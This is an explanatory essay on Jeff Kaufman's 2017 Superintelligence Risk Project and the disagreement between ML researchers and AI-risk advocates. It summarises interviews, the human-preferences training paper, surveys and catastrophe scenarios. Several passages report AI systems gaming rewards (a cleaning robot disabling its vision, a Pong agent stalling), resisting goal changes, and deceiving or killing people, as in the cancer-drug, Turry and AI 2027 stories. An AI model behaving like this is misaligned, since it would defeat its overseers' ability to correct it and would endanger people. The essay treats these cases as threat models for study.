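# Jeff Kaufman's 2017 Superintelligence Risk Project

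## What Kaufman set out to learn and how he went about it

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger in the Boston area, spent most of July 2017 trying to work out whether superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence much smarter than humans, might cause a global catastrophe, and whether anyone should already be working to prevent one. He read the main written arguments, interviewed researchers and posted notes on his blog as he went, under the name Superintelligence Risk Project. On 15 September, Kaufman (2017) ended the inquiry in *Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion* without taking either side.

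One side was effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and to direct money and careers to them. By mid-2017, the movement's careers-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, was urging many people to go into AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, had made the cause a priority, although Holden Karnofsky wrote in its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that there was "much room for debate" about ranking it so high.

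The other side was mainstream machine learning (ML), the field that builds systems that learn from data or trial and error rather than follow hand-written rules. As Kaufman understood them, most ML researchers thought nobody could usefully work on the problem yet. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated their objection on Slate Star Codex by suggesting that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer security in 1945, he might have proposed locking the punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them. Two days after Kaufman began, Grace, who studies AI forecasts at the research group AI Impacts, wrote that many big names in the field were concerned. The press often put the ML view more crudely, and Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quoted a *Popular Science* article that said genuine AI researchers were simply not worried, a claim that was already too strong in 2017.

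On 3 July, Kaufman (2017) wrote in *Superintelligence Risk Project* that nobody really knew why the two groups were so far apart. He wanted to explain that gap, not quantify the risk.

### The worry about objectives

Kaufman says the core of the concern is that people find it hard to specify what they care about. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who observed that many human tasks are poorly defined or play out over long periods, and that a sophisticated system can game any simple stand-in for them. He also quotes a more mathematical version by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If a system can adjust n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people cared about one of those.

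For example, suppose a program divides 100 units of water a day between fields (x) and a river (y), so x + y = 100. Each unit on the fields yields crops worth 3, and the program is told to maximise 3x. Here n is 2 and k is 1. The best answer is x = 100 and y = 0, which leaves the river dry. Suppose the owners also valued the river, at 30√y, but left that term out. Their true total, 3x + 30√y, peaks at 375 when x = 75 and y = 25, compared with 300 under the program's answer.

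A less capable program that only reached x = 80 would have given them about 374, very nearly the ideal. The same faulty objective does more damage when the optimiser is better, which is why people who worry about this problem focus on future systems. Kaufman remarks that in 2017 it was hard enough to get AI systems to do anything at all. The example also shows why Russell wrote "often" and not "always". The program drains the river because the river's water is useful on the fields. If the two did not compete, changing y would not help it meet its objective.

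Causing a global catastrophe rather than a dry river would take a far more capable system, probably at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as a human across the whole range of mental tasks. Even people who were worried about such a catastrophe disagreed widely about how it would happen and how likely it was. Kaufman noticed that much of what they wanted done in 2017 did not depend on settling these disagreements, only on disaster being likely enough to be worth trying to prevent.

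### A sceptic with friends on both sides

Kaufman had worked at Google for nearly five years to earn money to give away, and in *Leaving Google, Joining Wave* (2017) he put his donations over that time at more than half a million dollars. In January 2017 he moved to Wave, a company building a mobile money system in East Africa. Wave laid him off on 19 June because it had decided its engineers should not live in the United States. The next day, in *What's Next?* (2017), Kaufman compared his options by how much better each would make the world. One was AI, through either an ML engineering job or a PhD. Many people he respected had come to see AI risk as the most valuable thing for effective altruists to work on. He was "less convinced", but thought he should spend more time learning about it.

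Kaufman had had doubts about work on AI risk since at least 2015. In *Why Global Poverty?*, an effective altruism conference talk that he posted on 11 August that year, he argued that people succeed when they have good feedback loops and otherwise drift, and that work on AI risk had none. Researchers could decide that a safe AI needs certain properties and that certain theorems would help achieve them, then prove those theorems. Mathematicians might even admire the results. But if the researchers were wrong about which mathematics would help, he argued, nothing would ever reveal the mistake, and the work would still seem to be going well.

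Kaufman's complaint was about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Its main programme, agent foundations, was mathematical research on how an ideal AI should reason and make decisions. That same summer, MIRI explained that it chose problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with unlimited computing power and very simple goals. It then kept the problems on which mathematicians could make progress right away. This method starts far from any running system, so Kaufman's complaint had some basis.

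The complaint was narrower than the talk implied. Seven years later, in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*, Kaufman (2022) called the passage primarily a criticism of MIRI's approach and noted that it came about a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper, by Dario Amodei and others, set out safety problems that researchers could study in ordinary ML systems, where experiments do give feedback. So by 2017 there was a kind of safety work to which his old objection did not obviously apply. Even in 2015, five days after posting the text of the talk, he wrote in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015) that AI-risk advocates were wrong but not obviously so. He traced the disagreement to differing views on whether bringing additional people into existence matters morally, how well people can make progress without feedback, and what route AI research was likely to take.

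Kaufman (2017) announced the inquiry on 26 June in *Looking into AI Risk*, where he described himself as "close to both groups", with some technical background and some free time. He foresaw two outcomes, both of which assumed that he would reach a verdict. If he still thought AI risk a poor place to work, he might convince other effective altruists, and people about to enter the field could do something else. If he changed his mind, he might persuade some of his friends in machine learning, and perhaps find himself a career.

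### Reading, talking and posting

As readers made suggestions, the reading list grew to nineteen titles, plus whatever looked relevant in an 80,000 Hours syllabus. It ranged from popular introductions, such as the blog Wait But Why's long post on superintelligence, through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, to *Concrete Problems* and a technical paper on training AI systems from human preferences. Kaufman acknowledged that nearly all the authors thought AI risk deserved priority. The only exception on the first list was the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, who contributed an essay, though Kaufman later added a critical piece by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He asked readers for articles in which ML experts explained why they did not consider the risk a high priority, "if they exist". After a week he had read about two thirds of the pieces but nearly all of the words,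 because Bostrom's book is very long.

He therefore had to rely mostly on conversation for the sceptics' side. He did not want to publish anything against a source's wishes, so he let each interviewee choose between no write-up, an anonymous one and one under their own name. They could change their mind at any time, even after he had prepared a draft.

He went into the interviews with five guesses about where the disagreement lay:

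- whether current methods, with straightforward extensions and a lot of scaling, would be enough for AGI (Christiano's term for AGI reached that way is "prosaic AGI")
- whether it is worth working on problems that are probably not quite the right ones
- whether safety needs a strong theoretical foundation or just good engineering
- whether companies' ordinary wish for AI systems that do as they are told would take care of the problem
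- whether ML researchers would take the risk seriously as AGI came closer

By 10 July, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), Kaufman had given up on the last two of these guesses as explanations. Amodei had talked him out of the one about companies, and he had found that ML people who thought AGI was near generally did take the risk seriously. He next hypothesized that the sides differed mainly in how far off they thought AGI was, but declared this wrong about a week later.

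Posting as he went kept Kaufman motivated and brought in evidence. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Amodei replied in the comments, and he pointed readers to their replies. Dai (2017) shared one of Kaufman's posts in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk (by Jeff Kaufman)* on LessWrong, a forum where people had been discussing AI risk for years. All of this probably gave the advocates more chances to respond than the sceptics had.

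Kaufman's own index has eleven posts before the conclusion:

- 26 June: *Looking into AI Risk*, with the plan and the reading list
- 3 July: *Superintelligence Risk Project*, with the five guesses and a decision to spend about a month
- 4 July: *Conversation with Dario Amodei*
- 9 July: *Conversation with Michael Littman*, a computer science professor at Brown University
- 10 July: *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*
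- 11 July: *Technical Distance to AGI*, on how much conceptual and engineering work separates present systems from AGI, as distinct from how many years it will take
- 13 July: *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, a collection of catastrophe scenarios
- 14 July: *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck*, a professor who works on AI
- 18 July: *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II*
- 20 July: *Conversation with an AI Researcher*, who stayed anonymous
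- 27 July: *Yudkowsky and MIRI*
- 15 September: *Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion*

### How much weight the design can bear

Kaufman published only four conversations. In the conclusion he thanks fifteen people by name, and "several others" who spoke anonymously, for their help, so the names are not simply a list of interviewees. One of the fifteen, David Chudzicki, was a housemate with whom he discussed the questions. Several others on the list came from the side that wanted more work on AI risk. Amodei and Christiano had written items on the reading list, and Daniel Dewey was a program officer at Open Philanthropy, which had also named Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, another of the fifteen, as its scientific advisors. Kaufman used a convenience sample of people he knew or could reach who were willing to talk.

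Using a convenience sample is less of a problem for finding out why people disagree, because one articulate sceptic can supply a reason that a large multiple-choice survey would miss. But such a sample can't show how common a view is, and Kaufman sometimes made claims about that. On 10 July he wrote that most ML researchers probably thought AGI was too far off for safety work to be useful yet. He may well have been right, but he was a week into the project and had published only two conversations.

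Better evidence on the numbers came from AI Impacts, which had run a large survey of AI researchers in 2016 and would repeat it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. But surveys, unlike interviews, give no chance to ask respondents what they meant. A Slate Star Codex post on the 2016 results discussed respondents who rated AI research the hardest of all the listed jobs to automate, at 80 years, yet put the automation of every human job 125 years away. It was unclear whether they thought some unlisted job would take longer or had misread the question. A later project by Vael Gates partly combined the two methods by interviewing AI researchers with prepared questions, beginning with when they expected AGI.

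The publication rule also had a drawback. Kaufman delayed his conclusion partly to wait for one last set of conversation notes. He had drafted them and revised them with the interviewee until they accurately reflected the interviewee's views. The interviewee then decided against publishing them in any form. The rule was fair, and some people may have talked frankly only because of it. But that conversation could still have influenced Kaufman's conclusion, and readers can't check how.

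The more serious limit was his own expertise. He thought it was possible to understand the central questions better, such as how capable ML systems were and would soon become, but only with "much deeper ML knowledge than I have". When one expert confidently asserted something that another found absurd, he could report the disagreement and look for its source, but he could rarely tell who was right.

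In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II*, posted on 18 July at the start of his third week, Kaufman (2017) reported diminishing returns and planned to wrap up within a day or so. He also found the project isolating, and liked this kind of thinking only in moderation. He had applied for an EA grant when he expected to spend longer on the project, but withdrew after reaching the phone-interview stage. He wrote two more posts, then applied for jobs and worked on the house. On 17 August, in *Rejoining Google* (2017), he announced that he was returning to his old employer and to giving away about half of what he earned. He had been back at Google for more than two weeks when he wrote his conclusion, and he still had not settled the question about AI.

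## What the researchers told him

The four researchers whose views Kaufman published disagreed about whether anyone in 2017 could do anything useful to make AGI safe. None of them told him that AGI was impossible.

### Dario Amodei: goals should catch up

Kaufman approached Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, because he both did ML research and worried about AI risk. In Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei describes intelligence as predicting the environment, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, which made sense because many hard problems have goals that are simple to state, such as recognising handwriting or winning at Go. For other tasks, people can recognise a good result but can't write a formula for it.

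In 2017, the difficulty of specifying complicated goals mostly limited what people could use ML for. Amodei thought it could become dangerous if prediction and action got far enough ahead, because developers might then reach AGI with little practice at specifying such goals. He wanted researchers to work on goals now so that this work would keep up. This is a case for differential progress, which means trying to advance the safety-relevant parts of AI faster relative to the rest.

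Amodei also wanted safety work to be good ML research, worth doing even for someone with no interest in the long term. When a method has to make a real system do something new, researchers can see when it fails. Kaufman noted that this fitted his 2015 complaint about mathematical safety research. Besides work on goals, Amodei wanted more work on transparency (understanding how a system reaches its answers) and on adversarial examples (inputs chosen to make a system fail).

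Kaufman asked why altruists should pay for this when companies also want systems that do as they are told. Amodei replied that safety and transparency are hard research areas that bring some benefit in the short run and more in the long run, so companies tend to underinvest in them. There were also many more promising directions than researchers, so a lot depended on what individual researchers found interesting. Kaufman found this convincing. The argument is a good reason to expect companies to do too little, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall would be.

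Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had already listed five problems of this practical kind, which they illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on finding no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw out sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask people about every object.
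- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Simple fixes tend to fail. If designers penalise any change from the room's starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing things. They could instead penalise differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

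In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues avoided scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". This probably made the paper easier for ML researchers to accept. It also let them praise the work while denying that it had anything to do with AGI, as two of Kaufman's interviewees did.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

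Amodei's example of goal work was a paper he had just co-written. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A programmer normally writes the rule for the reward. Christiano and colleagues had a second neural network learn it from people's choices, through three processes that run at the same time:

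1. The system acts in a game or simulation and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of the reward that the second network predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of clips of that behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The second network adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

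If the predicted rewards over two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Totals of 2 and 1 give about 73%. The chance depends only on the difference between the totals, as with chess ratings. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

To save human time, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors on different random samples of the choices and showed people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They would show people a pair if the predictors gave the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being chosen, but not if all three gave it 90%. Kaufman singled out this feature, describing it as asking for feedback where the system is most uncertain. But the researchers called their version a crude approximation,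 and it made performance worse on some tasks.

The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each. The system matched or beat ordinary training on some of them but never got past the first level of Qbert with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time.

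In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. It was unclear how anyone could have written a reward for that by hand. But the researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, and each of the human-feedback results on the standard tasks came from a single run. The paper showed that the method could work with little human feedback, but gave less evidence of how reliably it would work.

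One of its failures is closely related to the worry about objectives. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, which led to very long rallies. The predictor had captured only part of the true reward, and the system maximised that part. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

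### Two professors who thought it was too early

Michael Littman, a professor at Brown, worked on specifying goals, and Christiano and colleagues cited a 2017 paper he co-wrote on learning from human feedback. In Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman called this kind of work a great research problem that would produce useful technology. But he didn't think it would help with AGI, because nobody knew what AGI would look like.

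Littman thought people would probably build machines as smart as humans eventually, but that this was very far off, especially in the conceptual and technical work required. He did not believe in "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built by scaling up existing techniques. Working with deep learning had left him less impressed with it, because when he tried to replicate results, he often found that they depended on many parameters being in just the right range. He concluded that nobody could productively work on superintelligence risk yet because so many breakthroughs were still needed.

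He also worried that people in AI risk, at MIRI for example, were making deductions that were consistent with each other but that nobody tested in the real world. He thought that if they couldn't tell whether they were making progress, they probably weren't. This argument doesn't apply to the kind of research Amodei wanted, which researchers test on running systems. Littman's separate argument against that research was that its results would not carry over to AGI.

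After the conversation, Littman emailed Kaufman a more basic objection. He thought the AI risk community started from a "cartoonish" understanding of intelligence and jumped to the conclusion that more raw computation would bring much more of whatever makes intelligence powerful. He also thought it was a mistake "to think of intelligence as a physical quantity" and trust the kind of extrapolation physicists can make about what happens when more energy or gravity is concentrated in one place. He wrote that people easily misread their own introspection and that the science of how creative ideas arise is very young.

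This is a strong objection to confident predictions of superintelligence, but it also weakens Littman's own position. If nobody understands intelligence well enough to say that more computation will produce it, it is hard to see how he could be confident that current techniques will not produce it.

Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, similarly thought that AGI was possible and could be a serious problem, but that nobody could productively work on it yet. He had looked at *Concrete Problems* and the human preferences paper before his interview with Kaufman (*Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck*, 2017), and thought both were good ML but very unlikely to make AGI safer.

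One of his reasons was about utility functions, which give each outcome a number so that an agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Economists use them because the mathematics is manageable, but Wiedenbeck thought they described real people badly. Suppose someone prefers clip A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of totals for the clips can make all three choices more likely than their opposites, so the method of Christiano and colleagues would have to treat at least one as a mistake. Wiedenbeck accepted that fitting utility functions to human behaviour would solve some problems. He thought it very unlikely to lead to AGI, but did not completely rule it out.

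Kaufman pressed Wiedenbeck on why AGI would look so different from current systems, but they "couldn't make progress there". Wiedenbeck thought that there were deep unanswered questions about what intelligence is, and that answering them would lead to very different systems. He thought deep learning might still be used in those systems to solve specific problems, but probably not as a critical component. He may have had good grounds for this intuition, but neither he nor Kaufman could turn it into an argument that someone like Amodei could check.

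### An industry researcher on hardware

The last person was a friend Kaufman knew from outside effective altruism who worked at one of the main industry labs. In Kaufman's *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), this researcher attributed the pace of ML almost entirely to hardware and data. The researcher thought that people in the mid-1950s, given the hardware and data of 2017, would have reached roughly the 2017 state of the art within ten to twenty years. As an example, the researcher cited backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks with many layers, which people worked out decades before they had enough computing power to do much with it.

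The researcher said the same about AlphaGo, the program that took Go from "ten years away" to "done" within a couple of years. On academic budgets, the work would probably have taken nearly ten years, but a company saw promising results and put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone had before.

The researcher therefore saw no point in trying to steer the field more than a few years ahead. If people neglect an area, faster hardware will soon make its problems easier, and researchers will catch up. If this is right, differential progress won't achieve much, and Amodei didn't need to worry that goal specification was lagging.

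But the AlphaGo story partly undercuts this conclusion. By the researcher's account, one company's decision brought a result forward by most of a decade. If a funder could do the same for safety research, the order in which developments arrive would change. The researcher could reply that the AlphaGo speedup took an enormous amount of money, which safety research did not have in 2017.

Kaufman thought the main disagreement with Amodei was over what share of the best research directions anyone was pursuing. If that share is small, a neglected area can stay neglected for a long time. He also saw a connection to how much work remained before AGI. If goal specification needs five years to catch up and AGI is thirty years away, neglecting it now does little harm, but if AGI is three years away, the neglect could matter a great deal.

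### Looking for the source of the disagreement

Kaufman had begun with five guesses about why the two sides disagreed. On 10 July, after publishing only the conversations with Amodei and Littman, Kaufman sorted the views he had met into three camps:

| Camp | View | Where Kaufman thought it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | AGI is too far away for anyone to know what it will be like. *Concrete Problems* is good ML but does nothing extra about superintelligence risk. | Most ML researchers and a high share of ML practitioners |
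| Improve current systems | AGI may come soon from similar systems, or it may come later but the lessons will carry over. | Especially AGI researchers, less so ML researchers in general |
| Theory first | Making AGI safe requires a solid understanding of intelligence and decision-making. | MIRI, with a fair amount of support in EA |

The people who thought it was too early and those who wanted to improve current systems seemed to disagree mainly about whether AGI would look like existing systems. ML researchers distrusted the theory-first approach mainly because they doubted that anyone could make progress without constantly testing ideas on real systems. People who favoured theory doubted the approach in *Concrete Problems* because they did not think that watching a system behave well was enough reason to trust it, and they wanted proof.

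Kaufman also suspected that effective altruists were more willing to value work that had perhaps a 15% chance of mattering but would matter a great deal if it did.

The next day, in *Technical Distance to AGI* (2017), he tried to reduce most of the disagreement among ML researchers to one number, the chance that current systems would lead to AGI within ten years. He guessed that most of the people he had talked to would agree that the questions in *Concrete Problems* would be very important for safety if the chance were 10%, and still interesting and useful research but "not altruistically important" if it were below 1%. He had not yet checked this with anyone, and planned to write back to ask each person whether it was right and what chance they would give.

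Kaufman's remark about long shots suggests that two people could agree on the chance of a catastrophe and still disagree about safety research, although his view implies that they should agree on both. Someone who puts the chance at 3% might support the research because a catastrophe would be so bad, while someone else with the same estimate might think the money would do more good elsewhere.

On 18 July Kaufman wrote that the hypothesis was incorrect. He did not explain why, but recommended comments by Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano and Amodei. The text of his posts does not include those comments.

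The conversations give some evidence against the hypothesis. Kaufman asked Littman what people should work on if AGI needed only more engineering on current technology. Littman found this hard to imagine, but thought that even then he probably wouldn't count loss of control among the most urgent problems. The industry researcher's main argument was about how neglected areas catch up, which doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. Kaufman's second camp included people who thought AGI was far away but still wanted to work on current systems.

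Kaufman still stressed technical distance. In the update that withdrew the hypothesis, he said his main takeaway from talking with Wiedenbeck was that Wiedenbeck believed this distance was very large. In September, he was still assessing safety work by asking how many breakthroughs and how much hardware improvement remained before human-level AI. These positions are consistent, because the distance can affect how valuable the work is without explaining most of the disagreement about it.

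### What surveys could and could not add

Kaufman knew about the 2016 survey that Katja Grace and others had published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, but he did not rely on it. His main takeaway from such surveys was that people were "giving pretty off-the-cuff answers without thinking very hard". The surveys were also about when AGI would arrive, while he wanted to know whether it would look like current systems.

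Interviews worked better than a questionnaire would have, because they also showed when a researcher had trouble with a question. Littman could have put a probability on prosaic AGI, but he could barely imagine the scenario. Wiedenbeck thought AGI would look very different but struggled to explain why.

For AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, Grace read written answers from more researchers and found that several categories of them came down to the view that AI looks great in the few examples people see, but those are a large part of what it can do, and it often fails on slight variations. This is close to Littman's point about brittleness, so his view was probably not unusual.

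The newest published results in the same survey series come from October 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Most of the questions were the same as in 2016. Respondents' 2016 estimate for automating all human jobs was 125 years, or around 2141, and the equivalent date in 2023 was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a faster shift on a different question, about when machines will be able to do every task as well as people, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

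The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 suggests that Kaufman had a point, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people talk aloud as they answered, and it asked about the same topic in several ways. These methods help to catch misunderstandings and measure the effect of wording, but they can't make respondents think for longer.

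The wording of the question affects whether researchers' forecasts meet Kaufman's threshold of a 10% chance within ten years. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027, which is well within that limit. They gave a 10% chance that every job would be automated by 2037, which is too late to meet it. Neither question covered whether the machines would resemble current ones.

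In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts reports that the median answer to such questions has been at least 5% in every round of the survey, including 2016. So even before Kaufman started, the typical respondent did not dismiss the danger. Researchers can hold this view and still have little interest in safety work. Wiedenbeck, whom Kaufman interviewed, thought AGI could be a serious problem but that it was too early to do anything about it.

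By 2023 most researchers agreed that work on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, although these risks included misinformation and inequality as well as extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Surveys can track such changes in opinion, but a common opinion can still be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, but both groups underestimated how fast AI would advance.

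## How the written case for AI risk fared

The sceptics Kaufman talked to often wanted an example of the catastrophe he was asking about. On 13 July, in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, Kaufman (2017) wrote that he had never seen one where he could say "yes, I see how that could happen". They all seemed "kind of silly" to him. He quoted five and asked whether anyone had better ones.

### Five scenarios

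- Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change the goal and turns the earth, then parts of space, into paperclip factories.
- Luke Muehlhauser imagined an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi. It turns everything it can into computers and gets rid of humans, who might otherwise stop it with nuclear bombs or rival AIs.
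- Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two co-authors imagined researchers asking an ML system how to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. They would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not with one that fills the world with fast robotic laboratories and damages the biosphere.
- 80,000 Hours imagined a drug company whose algorithms invent a cancer preventative that later kills everyone who has taken it.
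- Tim Urban, on Wait But Why, told the story of Turry, an AI that a startup trains to write marketing notes by hand. Its engineers connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later it kills every human, and then it covers the earth with stacks of notes.

Kaufman was fairly sure that nobody had intended the paperclip example to be realistic. It illustrates that a very capable system could have a pointless goal, and the digits of pi example shows that almost any goal would give such a system a reason to gather resources and remove threats. The Parkinson's example stops before any catastrophe because it is meant to raise the question of how to design a system that prefers the harmless plan. Only the drug and Turry examples describe how a disaster happens, so a lack of realism counts most against them.

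In the drug story, the algorithms get better at designing compounds until human involvement is impractical, and the company gives them more autonomy. Eventually it gives them the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer". They produce a drug that works well in early tests, and everyone starts taking it. Years later, a molecular clock in the compound releases a toxin. The algorithms had worked out that people who die early never get cancer, and they added a helpful drug to the toxin so that people would take it.

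Kaufman complained that examples like this are open to obvious "but why wouldn't you just ..." objections, which make critics much less willing to engage. He did not list the objections, but they are easy to find.

The scenario requires someone to ask for fewer cancers and nothing else, which seems unlikely. In a population with 1,000 new cases a year, a good drug might prevent 900, while a poison that kills everyone would prevent all 1,000 and so score higher. But medical researchers know about this problem and can count deaths from all causes. Chemists could presumably also look at the compound and ask what its timer was for. The timing is odd too, because if the timer started when each person took the drug, the first users would die first and everyone else would stop taking it. It is also unclear why a program for designing molecules would be able to predict what makes doctors and patients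 adopt a drug.

80,000 Hours could have answered the question about the goal. If the company added deaths to the objective, the system might choose a drug that makes people infertile, since people who are never born don't get cancer either. Each fix leaves something else out, as with the farmer's river. But the other questions are about how a bad objective would lead to the population's death, and that part of the story depends on people skipping checks they already make. Kaufman raised the example in conversation and later heard that 80,000 Hours might replace it.

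The Turry story has a similar gap, because the extract Kaufman quoted has no steps between Turry's hour online and the deaths a month later. The engineers' decision to put Turry online is believable, since they fear that competitors will get ahead. The least realistic detail now is the rule they break, under which every AI company keeps self-learning systems off the internet.

It is easy to write a believable story about nuclear war or bioterrorism, which Kaufman used as comparisons. The missiles exist, governments have plans for launching them, and Hiroshima showed what one bomb does to a city. Diseases have killed tens of millions of people. A sceptic can question how likely each step is, but can hardly deny that it is possible. In 2017, by contrast, nobody could point to a system anything like Turry.

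### Christiano's slower catastrophe

Kaufman recommended the replies he got from Yudkowsky, Christiano and a reader called Jim. On LessWrong, Dai wrote that Yudkowsky's reply "may be of particular interest" and mentioned having also written one, but quoted neither. Readers had commented through Facebook and Google Plus. Archive Team's *Google Plus* preserves a notice in which Google told users it would close their accounts on 2 April 2019 and start deleting the content.

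Christiano's comment about tasks that are hard to specify, which Kaufman quoted in his conclusion, also describes a slower disaster that doesn't require any single machine to turn against its makers. Many things that people care about may not get done well, while the world becomes more complicated and runs increasingly on values that are alien to them.

Christiano later described the middle stages of this account. When people notice that a measurable stand-in for what they want has gone wrong, they improve it or add restrictions, and for a while this works. Eventually the system becomes too complicated to repair by reasoning about it, so they have to make the repairs by trial and error too, again using some easily measured target. In the end, the many systems pursuing such targets work against any large attempt to fix the problem. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano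 compared the result to having ten bad employees for every human. Social arrangements might still keep the systems in check, but his best guess was that the systems would achieve their goals.

This is a better answer to Kaufman than any of his five examples, because it explains why fixing the objective wouldn't be enough. People fix it over and over until they can't keep up. A sceptic can still ask, as AXRP host Daniel Filan did, why people wouldn't take the work back. Competition is one plausible reason, since a company that returned to human workers might lose to one that did not. But the account is vague about how things end, and a badly run world is not necessarily a global catastrophe.

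### Does the argument need a story?

There is a good case that the lack of a likely, detailed scenario for AI catastrophe doesn't show that the risk is low. If a story has five steps, each 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 17%. Every further detail lowers that chance, even if it makes the story more convincing. But ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe with a 2% chance each would add up to 20%, even though a critic would be right to call each one unlikely. Asking exactly what a superintelligence would do doesn't help either. Someone playing a strong chess program can expect to lose without knowing how, because anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it does.

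But people expect to lose to chess programs because the programs have won so many games, and AI has no such record against humanity. The ten routes may also share a doubtful step, such as an AI hiding its intentions for years, in which case evidence against that step counts against all ten. Writing out a story is a good way to find such steps. A general argument can also contain a story that its readers don't notice. MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues from broad premises, including that AI progress won't stop at the human level and will probably continue quickly to superintelligence. Some safety researchers objected that a few years with roughly human-level AI would greatly change the situation, because people could use those systems for safety work.

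Sceptics can engage with an argument that describes no scenario if its premises are clear enough. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, Maciej Ceglowski set out six premises he thought Bostrom's case needed, from the fact that thinking minds exist to the claim that an AI will want to keep improving itself, whatever its goals. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) could then address his objections one by one.

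Ceglowski also described a useful precedent. Before the first atomic test, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They could calculate whether a specific reaction between nitrogen atoms would sustain itself, even though such a fire had never happened and they had no story about who would do what. The case for AI risk probably needs a similar mechanism, with steps people can check, more than it needs characters and dates. Christiano's account comes closer to this than the Turry story does, but nobody in 2017 could do the equivalent calculation.

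### Later attempts

One way around the problem is to start from things that have already gone wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) praised Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* for doing this. Russell discusses Facebook, algorithmic bias and self-driving cars to show that such systems do what people told them to do rather than what people wanted. He then argues that a superintelligence would have the same problem. Readers can check the early steps against the news. But people can usually notice and correct failures of this size, so the argument still needs a reason why they could not correct a superintelligence's failures.

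In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published the most detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as it uses each generation of AI to help build the next. Staff find evidence that one of their models is working against them, and must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese competitor is close behind. In one ending they slow down and regain control, and in the other they carry on and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons a few years later.

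AI 2027 gives a believable answer to the question "why wouldn't you just switch it off?": the people in charge think that switching it off means losing the race. Unlike the Turry story, it also covers the time between the first warning and the deaths. It drew the kind of engagement Kaufman had hoped a better example would bring, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. But much of the criticism was about the forecasts behind its dates. If those forecasts are weak, the events are less likely to happen in 2027, but that is little reason to think they could not happen in 2035.

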